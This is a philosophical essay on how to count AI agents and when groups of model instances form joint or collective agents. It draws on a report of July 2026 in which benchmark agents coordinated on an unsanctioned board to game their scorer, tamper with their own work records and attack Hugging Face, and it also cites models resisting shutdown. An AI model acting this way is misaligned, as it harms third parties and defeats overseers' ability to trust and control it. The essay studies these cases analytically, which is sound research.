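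Beckmann and Butlin say that the model-persona view also needs personas to have natural boundaries, and the evidence for these is limited. They describe a study by Lu and colleagues that had three open models answer questions in 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and recorded their internal activity. In the smallest model, Gemma 2 27B, four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles. That suggests a simple structure but not separate regions within it. Beckmann and Butlin find partial evidence for three such regions: the assistant, the malicious persona and the persona that claims to be conscious. If future training removed every persona except the assistant, the model-persona view would imply one mind per model, which is close to the conclusion of the argument from weights.

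### Counting by beliefs and desires

Arbel and colleagues have a practical reason to count agents. A fine or a ban deters an AI system only if it affects the thing whose goals are at stake. They define agents as "entities or collections of entities" that act to bring about a relatively coherent set of goals, and they count them by looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. Their test concerns behaviour, so it applies whether or not AI systems are conscious. They list six reasons why it is hard to apply:

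- In a swarm, such as the one on the home network, it is difficult to tell where one bundle ends and the next begins.
- Instances of models from different companies can work closely together, and one could count them by model, by instance or by the goals they share.
- An agent may receive new weights, new instructions and new context over the years, like the ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced until none of the originals remains. It is unclear when it has become a different agent.
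- Some instances exist for the length of one router job and others for years, which makes general rules hard to write.
- Two copies of an agent may each inherit a different part of the original's psychology, and it is unclear which of them, if either, is the original.
- Nobody can yet read a model's goals reliably from its weights, and behaviour can mislead. Two instances may act alike in pursuit of different goals, or differently in pursuit of the same one.

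Several of these also count against the argument from weights in another way. A Claude and a GPT that pooled their findings and pursued one goal might form a single bundle with no weights in common. An agent that kept its records, commitments and aims through an update might survive the loss of its old weights. Having the same weights is then neither enough for being one agent nor necessary for it.

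Which unit counts as the agent matters to developers too. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights, partly because some models try to avoid being shut down. Arbel and colleagues point out that this policy will not have the desired effect if the relevant goals belong to an instance, a thread or a swarm. Preserved weights contain neither the instance's context nor the task it was trying to finish. Conversely, if all instances of a model had unified goals, ending one conversation would not threaten those goals, because the other instances would carry on.

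#### What models treat as themselves

In 2025, Palisade Research, which tests AI systems, found that models that already resisted shutdown did so more when told that they were the only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. That is possible, but the instruction also made the shutdown sound more final, and the models may have responded only to that.

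A more recent report points the other way. According to *The Vatican, AI legal personhood, and Claude's constitution*, Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, identified more with particular instances of itself than with all of its instances collectively. A model's statements about itself depend heavily on its training and on the wording of the question, so neither result establishes where the agent's boundary lies.

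The wording of an experiment can suggest an answer. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a test in which a model talks to another agent and has to determine whether that agent is the same type of model or a different type imitating it. The model is asked whether the agent is "of the same model type as yourself", but the next sentence of the instructions refers to having decided "whether the agent is yourself". These are separate questions. A person can recognise a fellow Glaswegian from a few sentences without thinking they are the same person, and a model could likewise become very good at this test while treating every other instance as someone else.

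A model's view of what it is can still affect how many agents there are, because it can change the model's goals. If an instance's goal is for a task to get done, the goal may be met when another instance does it, but not if the goal is to do the task itself.

### Rational unity

The philosopher Carol Rovane gives a reason for ignoring both weights and hardware when counting agents. On her view, an agent is bounded by its rational unity rather than by a body. An agent is committed to resolving conflicts among its beliefs and aims and to forming an overall view of what to do based on them. Several human beings could in principle be one agent if they jointly made this commitment, and one human being could contain more than one agent.

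Instances with contradictory beliefs show how the view applies. Suppose one chat persuades an instance that a bridge is closed, and another chat persuades a second instance that it is open. If both instances belonged to one agent, that agent would be failing badly by its own standards, and millions of conversations a day would make it extremely irrational. But neither instance has overlooked anything, since neither had any way to learn of the conflict or any task that required it to find out. It is much simpler to count two agents, each of them reasonable.

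The supply office, by contrast, has to resolve conflicts between its buyers' register entries. If one buyer records that the manufacturer is reliable and another records that it isn't, and no one resolves the conflict, the office will order gloves from both suppliers or from neither. If the office has procedures for finding such conflicts and its instances act on the result, it has a good claim to rational unity, even if half of the instances run on another company's model.

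Rovane's view has trouble with degrees of unity. The office might reconcile its beliefs about suppliers every hour and never compare the reviewers' beliefs about anything else. It would then be unified for buying gloves, while each reviewer would be unified across a much wider range of matters. We can say that both the office and the reviewers are agents, but then unity alone doesn't tell us which of them made a given decision. That depends on the procedures and contexts behind the decision.

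### Whether the members have to be agents

List's three conditions concern the beliefs, goals and actions of a system as a whole, so a system can satisfy them whatever its parts are. But most of List and Pettit's theory is about groups whose members make their own judgments. If a system's parts make no judgments, there are none to aggregate and no discursive dilemma to avoid. The system may still be an agent, but it would be a distributed single agent, not a group agent.

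The supply office could work in two ways. In the first, each subagent copies the date from one delivery record and shuts down, and a program uses the dates to choose a supplier. In the second, each subagent investigates a supplier for several hours, decides which records to request, and defends its conclusion when another subagent objects. The subagents are hardly agents in the first version, but in the second they are members of the office. Both versions could run on the same weights, so the weights don't determine whether a collection is a group agent or a single distributed agent.

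Lewis-Martin (2022), in *What kinds of groups are group agents?*, uses strikes to show that a company's aims are separate from its members' aims. If the employees' attitudes always matched the company's, a strike would make no sense. The example also helps to identify the members. A subagent that can decline an order based on its own view of the evidence could, in a sense, go on strike. The subagent that copies out dates can't do this, because it stops working only when it malfunctions.

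This doesn't draw a sharp line, because many subagents choose their own search terms but have no say over the task. A group agent needs members who could have views of their own, but they don't have to disagree with it often. Lewis-Martin holds that in normal conditions, members acting in their roles have almost no freedom to depart from the group's aims, and he notes that Apple carried on after Steve Jobs died.

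### Whether the collection has to sustain itself

Lewis-Martin's main claim is that before we ask what a group believes, we have to say what makes it an individual, separate from its surroundings and from other systems. He argues that the usual accounts of group agency neglect this. A desk with a lamp, a pen and a notebook is a system only for someone who uses it as one, but an agent has to separate itself from its surroundings, however an observer finds it convenient to draw the boundary.

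He takes his answer from enactivism, an approach that explains minds and agents through the activity by which living things keep themselves going. An autonomous system, in this sense, is one whose processes actively produce and sustain it, and which runs down or fails if any of these processes stops. A rock persists as long as its physical bonds hold, but an organism has to keep replacing its material, and a company its staff. A company depends on customers as an organism depends on food, but customers and food are not parts of the systems they sustain.

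By this standard, shared weights hardly matter. The weights came from the developer's training run, not from the instances, and running one instance doesn't keep another going. The million chats don't meet the standard, because anyone could close half of them without affecting the rest. The eighteen Claudes come only slightly closer. The orchestrator starts the others, but they don't keep the orchestrator running, and if one of them stops measuring its channel, the others can finish their work.

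A collection of instances can be an agent even if an operator pays for its electricity and computers. It depends on these as an organism depends on food. It is harder to say who maintains its organisation. In the supply office as described so far, each instance runs for a few hours and something has to start its replacement. If the operator's staff or an external program does this, the process that sustains the office lies outside the instances. One could count the staff as part of the agent, but then the agent is an organisation of people and instances, much like an ordinary company.

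Suppose instead that the instances start their own replacements, brief them from the register, repair faults in the register and drop procedures that no longer work, while the operator supplies only power and computers. The office is then much closer to Lewis-Martin's autonomous system. The operator could still turn it off, but a bank can close a company by calling in its loans, and we don't usually say that the company was never an agent. A strict enactivist might reply that a company has to earn the money that keeps it going, whereas the office depends entirely on the operator's willingness to pay for it. Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation" in which AI systems hold property and pay for their own computing, which would weaken this reply.

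It is doubtful that every agent has to pass this test. Pettit's robot sets bottles upright but does nothing to maintain itself, so it satisfies his account of agency and fails the enactive one. The two accounts also disagree about plants. Pettit denies that a sunflower is an agent, whereas Lewis-Martin thinks that plants appear to satisfy the basic criteria for agency. If the robot is an agent, the fact that a scheduler starts the supply office's instances is no reason to deny that the office is one too.

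The enactive condition is more useful than List's conditions for identifying which collection is the agent. An office, the hospital that runs it and perhaps a purchasing team within it can all meet List's conditions, which don't determine where one ends and the next begins. To find the boundary, Lewis-Martin would look for the processes that keep one another going. An operator can look for these by stopping one process at a time, such as the reviews, the upkeep of the register or the briefing of new instances, and observing which others fail if nobody repairs them.

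## When instances share an intention

Instances can act together without keeping one another running. The ten instances that searched an archive for one letter divided the work and helped one another, though none of them started or maintained another. Their search counts as joint action only if they shared an intention, and philosophers disagree about what sharing an intention requires.

Philosophers mostly agree that having the same goal is not enough to share an intention. John Searle imagines business school graduates who have all learned that people help humanity best by pursuing their own selfish interests. Each sets out to help humanity this way, knowing that the others are doing the same. In a second version, the graduates make a solemn pact before they part to help humanity together by each being selfish. They behave exactly as they did in the first version, but Searle holds that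 only the graduates who made the pact have a collective intention.

Copies of one model start out like the graduates without a pact. They have the same training, and each may know that others like it are at work. Four well-known accounts disagree about what else the copies would need in order to share an intention.

### Four accounts of a shared intention

Michael Bratman builds a shared intention out of the ordinary intentions of individuals. On his account, two people share an intention to paint a house if they meet these conditions:

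- Each intends that the two of them paint the house.
- Each intends that they do it because of both people's intentions, and through detailed plans that fit together.
- All of this is common knowledge between them. Each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on.

Two people who intend to paint a house together can have different plans as long as there is some way to paint it that is compatible with both. In Bratman's example of plans that clash, two gangsters each intend that the two of them go to New York, and each plans to get there by throwing the other into the boot of a car. Two instances' plans would clash in the same way if each intended that "we" deliver a report and each planned to overwrite the other's draft.

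Margaret Gilbert thinks that Bratman leaves out obligation. If two people are walking together and one strides ahead without a word, the other is entitled to rebuke her. Gilbert explains this by saying that the two have a joint commitment, which people create when each openly expresses readiness to be committed with the others to doing something "as a body". Nobody can cancel a joint commitment alone, as they could a private plan.

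On Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller's account, a member of a group has a "we-intention" if he intends to do his part of the joint action, believes that enough others will do theirs for it to succeed, and believes that the members mutually believe this. Searle designed his graduates as a counterexample. He argues that even without a pact, each intends to do his part and expects the others to do theirs. Defenders of Tuomela and Miller can reply that without a pact there is no joint action, so a graduate has no "part" to do.

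Searle concludes that we-intentions are a basic kind of intention that cannot be broken down into "I intend" plus beliefs about other people. They exist in individual minds, so someone could have one while wrongly believing that others are involved. An instance that thinks it is working with nine copies could therefore have a we-intention even if the operator never started them, but it would not share it with anyone.

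### What one system prompt can do

A system prompt is text that a developer puts at the start of an instance's context, before any user request. Ten instances with the same system prompt have the same instructions, but whether they share an intention depends on what information the prompt contains about the other instances.

Suppose the developer of the archive search tries three prompts. A bare prompt tells each instance to find the letter and doesn't mention the others. A team prompt adds that all ten instances have received this same text and assigns each a thousand letters. A roll-call prompt also sets up a message channel and asks each instance to say there, before any of them starts, whether it accepts its share.

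| Account | Bare prompt | Team prompt | Roll-call prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bratman | No | Only if each instance intends that the ten succeed, and would adjust to the others | Yes, on the same condition, which is now easier to meet |
| Gilbert | No | No, since nobody has expressed readiness to anyone | Yes, if an instance can bind itself |
| Tuomela and Miller | No | Yes, if each instance intends to do its share | Yes |
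| Searle | No | Depends on whether each instance represents the search as something "we" are doing | The same |

The team prompt can create common knowledge because it refers to itself. Instance 4 reads that all ten have this text. It can infer that instance 7 has read the same sentence, that instance 7 can infer the same about instance 4, and so on without limit. If the prompt said only "you are one of ten reviewers", instance 4 would not know what the others had been told, so it could not make even the first of these inferences. Shared weights may help, because an instance that knows the others are copies can use its own reading of a sentence to predict theirs. But the instance has to trust that the prompt is accurate. If the developer sent the text to instance 4 alone, instance 4 has a false belief and there is no common knowledge.

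Bratman's other conditions are harder to satisfy by prompt alone. An instance might read its thousand letters and report back without caring whether the search succeeds. Its plan would fit the others only because the developer made them fit. On Bratman's view, someone who intends that *we* find the letter will tend to help when a partner gets stuck. In the earlier example, the instances that took over part of instance 7's share did this. Without a message channel, they could not have known that it needed help.

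On Gilbert's account, the team prompt amounts to ten separate orders. She allows one person to commit others only if they have jointly given that person the authority, and instances that have just started have given nobody that authority. The roll-call comes closer to creating a shared intention, but one might doubt that "I accept" expresses readiness when the model's training makes it accept almost any harmless request.

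### "That I do it" and "that it be done"

The same prompt can also give each instance a different goal. If a developer tells ten instances "get the highest score you can on your test", "you" refers to a different instance each time. Philosophers call such words indexicals, so the resulting goal, *that I do it*, can be called an indexical goal. "Keep the wards stocked" instead sets an impersonal goal, *that it be done*, which is satisfied whoever does the stocking.

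Arbel and colleagues use a pair of twins to show why a shared intention matters to the law. Twins who each care only about themselves are two agents, however alike they are, but the law must treat twins as one agent if they don't care which of them succeeds. Suppose one of these twins commits fraud and a court bars her from business. If the other can carry on in her place, the ban does little to set back their goal, and neither has much reason to refrain from fraud next time.

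This is a good argument about where to direct a penalty, but the indifferent twins still have two sets of beliefs. One may not know what the other is doing and may undo her work by accident. Impersonal goals also do not amount to a shared intention. Two strangers who each want a river to be clean, and who each pick litter from one bank without knowing about the other, have the same wish but no shared intention. Bratman's account allows people to share an intention for different reasons, so two burglars who each care only about their own half of the money can still share an intention to commit a burglary together.

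Tuomela's later work connects the two distinctions. In the fullest kind of cooperation, which he calls the we-mode, a group's goal is satisfied for one member only if it is satisfied for all of them. A we-mode goal can therefore be "that we find a method by which any of us can pass," but not "that I pass my test."

One way to tell how far an instance's goals are impersonal is to look at what it gives up for others. Suppose that an instance can end its own run early to produce information that would help the rest. Let p be its chance of success if it carries on, n the number of others who would benefit, d the amount by which the information would raise each one's chance, and w the weight that the instance gives to another's success compared with its own. It should end its run if

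w × n × d > p

Let w be the weight an instance gives another instance's success relative to its own, so that selfish twins have w = 0 and indifferent twins have w = 1. Suppose an instance has a probability p = 0.1 of succeeding, and ending its run would raise the chance of success of each of n = 300 other instances by d = 0.001. By ending the run, it gives up 0.1 expected successes of its own and adds 0.3 across the others, so it should do so if w is above one third. If p is close to zero, almost any concern for others is enough. A sacrifice is therefore weak evidence of concern for others if the instance thought it had already failed.

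### The message board of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to write to one another, and several hundred of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest outside account of what they wrote and why is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

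Each agent was working on its own task from ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests hacking skills. To pass, it had to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a secret string of text as proof. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way. Agents assigned these programs looked for ways to cheat, and some came across traces of other agents. OpenAI writes that it usually intends its agents to stay isolated, but lets them delegate work and exchange messages in a fraction of cases. Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

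METR attributes about 95% of the attackers to a model it calls HPIM ("highly-persistent internal model") and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as an internal research prototype that was not intended for release. Shared weights may still have made cooperation easier. The message that opened the main board was a plea for help in a few abbreviated words, and METR often saw agents understand such messages at once. METR suggests that instances of the same or similar models, working on similar tasks, already shared much of the context.

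No prompt gave the 1,200 instances a common goal. Each had a separate test, with instructions like the bare prompt in the archive, so any intention they shared had to come from the board itself or from their training. A researcher at OpenAI told METR that the agents had learned in some settings to collaborate with other agents, which may be why they treated requests from strangers as instructions. METR did not investigate this.

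#### Roles, plans and rules

The agents soon had roles. The one that started the board called itself PHASEONE10841 after its task. About ten hours later, a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget arrived and introduced itself as PHASEONE[big] (METR withheld part of the name). PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes so it could take over the research. PHASEONE[big] then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed work on. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work traceable to PHASEONE[big]. Some agents served as recruiters, others owned a piece of shared equipment, and during the attack many specialised in what they called "lanes". Different agents coordinated the attack, and PHASEONE[big] was not the main coordinator.

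There was also something like a common plan. Within hours, the agents had a way to work out the secret string for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also check how they got the string. To get past this check, PHASEONE[big] set agents to work on three projects: swapping the programs for easier ones, altering the records of their own work, and interfering with the grading. OpenAI had not set up any such check. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the findings, Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) calls the attack on Hugging Face an offshoot of this work. Most of the attackers hoped to find out how the scorer worked. In Bratman's terms, the attack was a subplan of a plan to cheat.

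The agents settled many questions by announcing a plan and waiting for objections, using messages marked HOLD, VETO and GO. One small team kept a file that only agent B was allowed to write. The file disappeared and B did not answer. Agent D had a backup but hesitated, asking itself, "Is violating single writer worse than missing?" It looked up how the team had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, heard no veto and restored the file. B later came back, thanked D for taking over, and wrote that it would hold off writing and monitor the target program.

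In another case, an agent asked the board to approve or veto its emailing a researcher for access to a private dataset. A second agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person into giving something up), and the first agent dropped the idea.

This aggregation procedure requires unanimity but counts silence as agreement. It worked less well when agents applied it carelessly. One agent gave the others about forty seconds to object to a risky proposal, heard nothing and went ahead. Moen's point about agenda setters applies because whoever sets the deadline can decide the outcome. Another agent noted that it was still respecting a hold that many of its peers were ignoring.

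#### What the agents wanted

METR had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour for new arrivals and list the reasons each gave. Most gave several. METR did not have time to check the classification in detail.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to their task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
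| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

Most of these reasons concern an agent's own task, and a method for fooling the scorer would have helped every agent. To that extent, the agents using the board were like List's villagers providing a public good. A villager might free-ride by letting others dig the well and then drawing water from it, but METR did not notice agents free-riding in this way. Agents shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and one thought it might be unfair to keep a finding to itself.

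Some agents went further and risked their own runs. The recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and asked them to try experiments that could end their run or ruin their chance of passing. An agent called KAM1196A promised to take part in one, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told it that it had nothing to lose, that the result would help hundreds of others, and "please honor commit". KAM1196A reasoned that its gut was against throwing away the rest of its budget but that "continuity and fairness says go", and it decided to keep its promise. METR could not confirm that it went through with the experiment.

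This exchange fits Gilbert's account well because one party tries to back out, another claims the standing to rebuke it, and the first accepts that it is bound. But KAM1196A's decision also rested on a calculation. It believed that it had spoiled its chances by seeing the secret string in a way the scorer would detect, so its p was low. EARLY[big], an agent with a very large remaining budget, gave in for the same reason: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." When p is near zero, even a small w is enough to make sacrifice rational.

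Agents that had something to lose are more informative. Agent 49903 had proposed that agents leave behind a script to report on the scorer after they submitted their answers. It prepared one but removed it minutes before submitting, because it was more than 90% confident in its answer and feared that the script might spoil it. In the reasoning that METR quotes, it considers its own odds but not the benefit to hundreds of others. Another agent added such a script despite seeing no use in it for itself, because the board was a "shared pool". These examples suggest that w was above zero for many agents and well below one for at least some. The agents most resemble a third pair of twins, who care about each other but put themselves first.

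#### The agents who did not join

About 500 of the 1,200 agents on the board took no part in the attack. METR does not describe them directly, but it counted 533 active agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90% of these quickly joined. At most about 50 of the agents that stayed out therefore came from this group. The other 450 or so must have stopped running before the attack, or arrived shortly before it or after it began. Agents that arrived during the attack also joined very quickly, so most of the 450 had probably stopped before it began or arrived as it was fading.

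Few of the 500 can therefore have refused. METR describes one agent that judged the activity malicious and kept away. Another carried on but held back from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk. Many others recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. One wrote that the task was impossible, noted "peers doing it", and concluded that it should continue.

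Which model an instance ran on may have affected whether it joined the attack. A search for transcripts that mentioned the board found 1,074 from HPIM and 122 from Sol. Sol produced about a tenth of these transcripts, but only about a twentieth of the attackers were Sol instances. Sol's instances may have been less willing to join, or more of them may have been running at other times. The figures are too rough to show whether either explanation is right.

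#### Joint action or group agent?

The 700 agents were more than an aggregate, because what one agent did changed what the others did. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent reported a breakthrough. But the agents also had different information, argued, doubted one another's messages and sometimes refused requests, so they were not a single distributed agent either.

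Joint action fits much better, especially for the small teams. Agent D's team had a plan and compatible roles, and its members knew what the others were doing. The team meets Bratman's conditions about as well as a group of people working by email. Common knowledge is the weak point for all 700 agents together. By July 9 the list of top-level messages on the board took up 14 megabytes, far more than any agent could read, so most of them knew only their own part of the work. Bratman developed his account for small groups. The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro has loosened it for large ones, in which most people follow a plan that others designed and need not care whether it succeeds. An agent that joined a lane because a coordinator assigned it there fits Shapiro's description. It also fits Tuomela and Miller's, since it intended to do its part and could see that others were doing theirs.

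Searle's account is the hardest to apply because the word "we", which appears throughout the agents' reasoning, does not reliably express a we-intention. An agent often used it for itself alone. When EARLY[big] weighed up "our own utility", it meant its own as opposed to the team's, and an agent that wrote "we just poisoned ourselves" was describing its own mistake. Agents tended to call the others "peers", "team" or "collective". A researcher who counted pronouns would therefore greatly overestimate how collective the agents' intentions were.

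The case for a group agent is weaker. The board had no procedure for reaching a judgment that bound all its users, and nobody could speak for it. On July 13, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, some agents began to sign their messages with cryptographic keys. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and signed 429 messages. Each key identified one agent, and the board had no key of its own. In the algorithmic corporation that Arbel and colleagues propose, by contrast, every official action would carry a certificate identifying the corporation itself. Of Pettit's five elements of group agency, the board most clearly lacked an authorised voice.

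List's explanation premise supports the same conclusion. METR writes that "the board believed" the scorer would check how agents got the string. That belief explains much of what happened, but individual agents held it, having got it from the paper or from one another's messages, so ascribing it to the board as well explains nothing more. Some agents also treated the board as an authority, which is harder to dismiss. One took the absence of a hold as permission to use access it had obtained. Still, its own belief about what the others would tolerate explains its conduct.

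Agent D's team is the best candidate for a group agent. It had a rule about who could write the file, a record of past decisions, and an aim that its members kept pursuing while the agent in charge was missing. But METR's account covers a single episode, and the members' own plans can still explain what the team did.

METR's evidence is also least complete on how the agents were organised. It searched the transcripts for team structures but had no time to read most of the results. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind some of the attackers, did nearly all of the reading, and METR warns that it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. If so, the case for a group agent is weaker still. OpenAI also withheld some details of HPIM's training that might show whether the model had learned to obey other agents. METR could not question HPIM because OpenAI had deactivated it.

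The most useful evidence may come from after July 13, when METR's investigation ended. Around 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack. METR suspects that something outside the agents ended their runs. Activity then fell sharply, as one would expect if the organisation depended on those agents' contexts, but it also fell because so many participants had gone and the attack had revealed nothing useful about the scorer. Later, a new set of agents found the board and adopted the practice of signing messages. If they also honoured promises and holds left by the earlier agents, the board carried commitments that outlasted the instances that made them, like the supply office's promise to pay in sixty days. If they only copied a useful technique, the board was closer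 to a shared record used by successive groups of cooperating agents.

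## Testing for collective agency from behaviour

To test whether the newcomers to the message board honoured the earlier agents' promises, an investigator could, for example, delete an old hold and see whether the newcomers then went ahead. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, by Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, bases a mathematical definition on checks of this kind. Several agents form a collective agent when a simpler model, with one agent in place of the many, correctly predicts what happens after someone intervenes on the members or their surroundings. The definition concerns behaviour alone, so it is closer to interpretivism than to List's demand for internal states.

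### Agents as policies that respond

A causal game is a diagram of a situation in which one or more parties make decisions. Its nodes are decisions, chance events and payoffs, and arrows run from each node to the nodes it affects. In the hospital supply office, the decision might be which manufacturer to order from, the chance event might be whether the gloves arrive, and the payoff might be a number that rises when the wards have gloves and falls as the cost rises.

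Jørgensen and colleagues add a second layer, in which every variable has a mechanism that fixes its value. The mechanism of a delivery is the probability that it arrives. The mechanism of a decision is a policy, which gives the probability of each choice for any information the decision-maker might have. Mechanisms can respond to one another. For example, if a manufacturer loses half its drivers, a buyer who hears about it may change her policy.

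Three definitions build on this:

- **Rationality relation:** a list, for every setting of the other mechanisms, of the policies that a decision-maker with a given utility could rationally adopt. Under best-response rationality, the main version in the paper, these are the policies with the highest expected utility.
- **Agent:** a decision's mechanism whose policy is always on that list, whatever the other mechanisms are.
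- **Non-trivial agent:** an agent that, given the same information, chooses differently under at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

Suppose a box of gloves costs 10 euros from the manufacturer and 12 from the rival. The hospital pays on ordering, and each box that fails to arrive costs it another 50 euros. The rival delivers 95% of boxes, so its expected cost per box is 12 + 50 × 0.05 = 14.50 euros. The manufacturer delivers a share m, so its expected cost per box is 10 + 50 × (1 − m). A buyer who wants the lowest expected cost should stay with the manufacturer while m is above 0.91 and switch when it falls below. A buyer who switches when m drops from 0.95 to 0.88 has responded as the definition requires, unlike a standing order that continues regardless of m.

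The result depends heavily on the choice of utility, because a constant utility makes every policy equally good and so makes everything an agent. A stone, for example, is perfectly rational if its utility is the same wherever it lies. The non-trivial condition excludes the stone because it never changes its policy, but a mechanism that changes its policy haphazardly still fits a constant utility. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that such a description makes no real predictions, which is the only reason it makes no false ones.

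### Replacing many agents with one

A detailed model of the supply office has a node for every instance, and a simple one has a single node for the office. Two translations connect them. One, written τ, turns the members' actions into an action of the group, for example by adding up ten orders. The other, written ω, turns an intervention on the members into an intervention on the group. The simple model is a valid abstraction of the detailed one if

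P(τ(V) after intervention y) = P\*(V\* after intervention ω(y))

V stands for the variables of the detailed model and V\* for those of the simple one. On the left, one intervenes on the members, runs the system and then translates the outcome. On the right, one translates the intervention and runs the simple model. The two sides must match for every intervention that ω covers, including no intervention at all. If the group's node in the simple model is an agent, the members can count as a collective agent. The abstraction is strong if, in addition, every intervention on the simple model corresponds to a possible one on the detailed model.

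The paper's first example is the actor-critic system, which is common in machine learning. The actor chooses an action, leading to a new state of the world that may bring a reward. The critic predicts the reward for each action. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction, and the critic's utility rises with the accuracy of that prediction. Neither part is trying to maximise reward.

Suppose the reward comes with probability 0.2 in a bad state and 0.9 in a good one. Action 0 leads to the good state 30% of the time and action 1 leads there 80% of the time. The critic does best by predicting 0.41 for action 0 and 0.76 for action 1, so the actor chooses action 1. If action 0 is changed to lead to the good state 90% of the time, the critic's prediction for it rises to 0.83 and the actor switches. A single reward-maximising agent would make the same choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that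 the choices match for all such probabilities, so a model with one reward-maximising agent is a strong abstraction of the system.

The result solves a puzzle raised by a graphical method designed for single agents. The method had suggested that neither part has an incentive to influence the state, although the whole system plainly steers towards rewarding states. Kenton and colleagues had proposed the one-agent model in 2023 without arguing for it.

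The one-agent model covers changes to the world, but it has no node for the critic, so working out what happens when a hacker tampers with the critic requires the detailed model. Whether a system is a collective agent in this sense therefore depends on which interventions the modeller includes.

A common goal does not guarantee a collective agent either. In another of the paper's examples, two agents share a payoff of 1 if both choose option 0, 2 if both choose option 1, and nothing if they choose differently. A single agent making both choices would always pick option 1 for both. But two agents that each best respond to the other can get stuck at option 0, because neither gains by switching alone, so the one-agent model is not a valid abstraction. The model becomes valid if each agent assumes that the other will adapt to its choice, which the paper calls first-mover rationality. Two copies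 of one model that both want the wards stocked might therefore fit the one-agent model or might not, depending on how each reasons about the other.

### A simulated vote

Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how well the one-agent model fits groups that vote. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, each country voting on how much to pollute. Citizen i of country c has the utility

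U = a·q − b·q² − d·Q²

where q is the country's pollution, Q is the world's, and a, b and d differ from citizen to citizen. The interventions lower some citizens' a, as a tax or a campaign might. In the detailed model, all 1,000 citizens are players, and the outcome is a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing their own vote alone. In the simple model, the players are the five countries, each with a utility of the same form.

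The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 sample interventions to learn ω, which translates the citizens' changed preferences into the countries' changed preferences. They tested the predictions on 500 new interventions. The baseline in the table always predicts the pollution levels from before any intervention. Errors are mean absolute errors summed over the five countries.

| Voting procedure | Error of the baseline | Error of the one-agent model | Difference |
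|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95% lower |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 89% lower |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9% higher |

Under VCG voting, citizens report their utilities, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. Money transfers give citizens an incentive to report honestly. Adding up citizens' utilities gives a function of the same form, so a VCG country is exactly an agent. The remaining error of 0.062 comes from the network's imperfect learning. Median voting has no such proof, but the one-agent model still predicts it well.

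Under the third procedure, each country draws one citizen at random to be dictator, and that citizen's preferences decide the outcome. Every dictator acts rationally, but the country's goal changes with the draw, so the same intervention can lead to different pollution levels, which no single utility for the country can predict. The baseline's error is almost four times as large as under the other procedures, which suggests that the draw matters much more than the interventions. A network that learns from such noisy outcomes can easily do worse than a constant guess.

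The randomness causes this failure, not the dictatorship. If the same citizen decided every time, the country would fit the one-agent model perfectly, with that citizen's utility as its own. A group whose orchestrator decides alone would also pass, although the orchestrator's beliefs are no more the group's than a dictator's are. The translation ω would reveal this, because only changes to the orchestrator would alter the group's apparent goal.

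Copies of one model could pass a behavioural test for collective agency even under a random dictator, a procedure in which one randomly chosen member makes each decision. If three reviewers have the same instructions and evidence, it hardly matters which one the operator draws. The group would then look like one agent because its members are alike, so a test for instances has to distinguish similarity among members from organisation.

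### Instances with fixed policies

Proposition 16 of the paper gives conditions under which a group is not a non-trivial agent. It assumes a strong abstraction in which one node stands for the group, and it has two conditions:

1. The translation of the information on which the group acts is injective, meaning that it never merges two different pieces of information into one.
2. Every member has an independent mechanism, meaning that its policy stays the same whatever the other mechanisms are.

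If both hold, the group's node is not a non-trivial agent. To prove this, take any two settings of the simple model's other mechanisms. Because the abstraction is strong, intervening on the detailed model can produce each setting. By condition 2, the members follow the same policies in both settings. By condition 1, the group therefore makes the same choices given the same information in both settings.

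Condition 1 is needed because a coarse description can make a fixed policy seem to change. Suppose reviewers always drop a supplier after a ten-day delay and never after a one-day delay. If the share of delays that are long rises from 10% to 80%, an investigator who records both kinds as "late" will see the share of late suppliers dropped rise from 10% to 80% too. The office will seem to have become stricter, though the reviewers' policy is the same.

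To apply condition 2 to AI instances, we have to decide what counts as an instance's policy. One natural choice is the function p(· | cᵢ, x, θ), where the weights θ and the standing instructions cᵢ are fixed and x is whatever the instance reads while working. If the airlines make Thursday cheaper and nobody updates the weights or the instructions, the million chats that recommended flying on a Tuesday will respond to any given question exactly as before. Condition 2 therefore holds, so the million chats cannot be a non-trivial agent in a model that keeps all the users' questions distinct, however uniform their advice.

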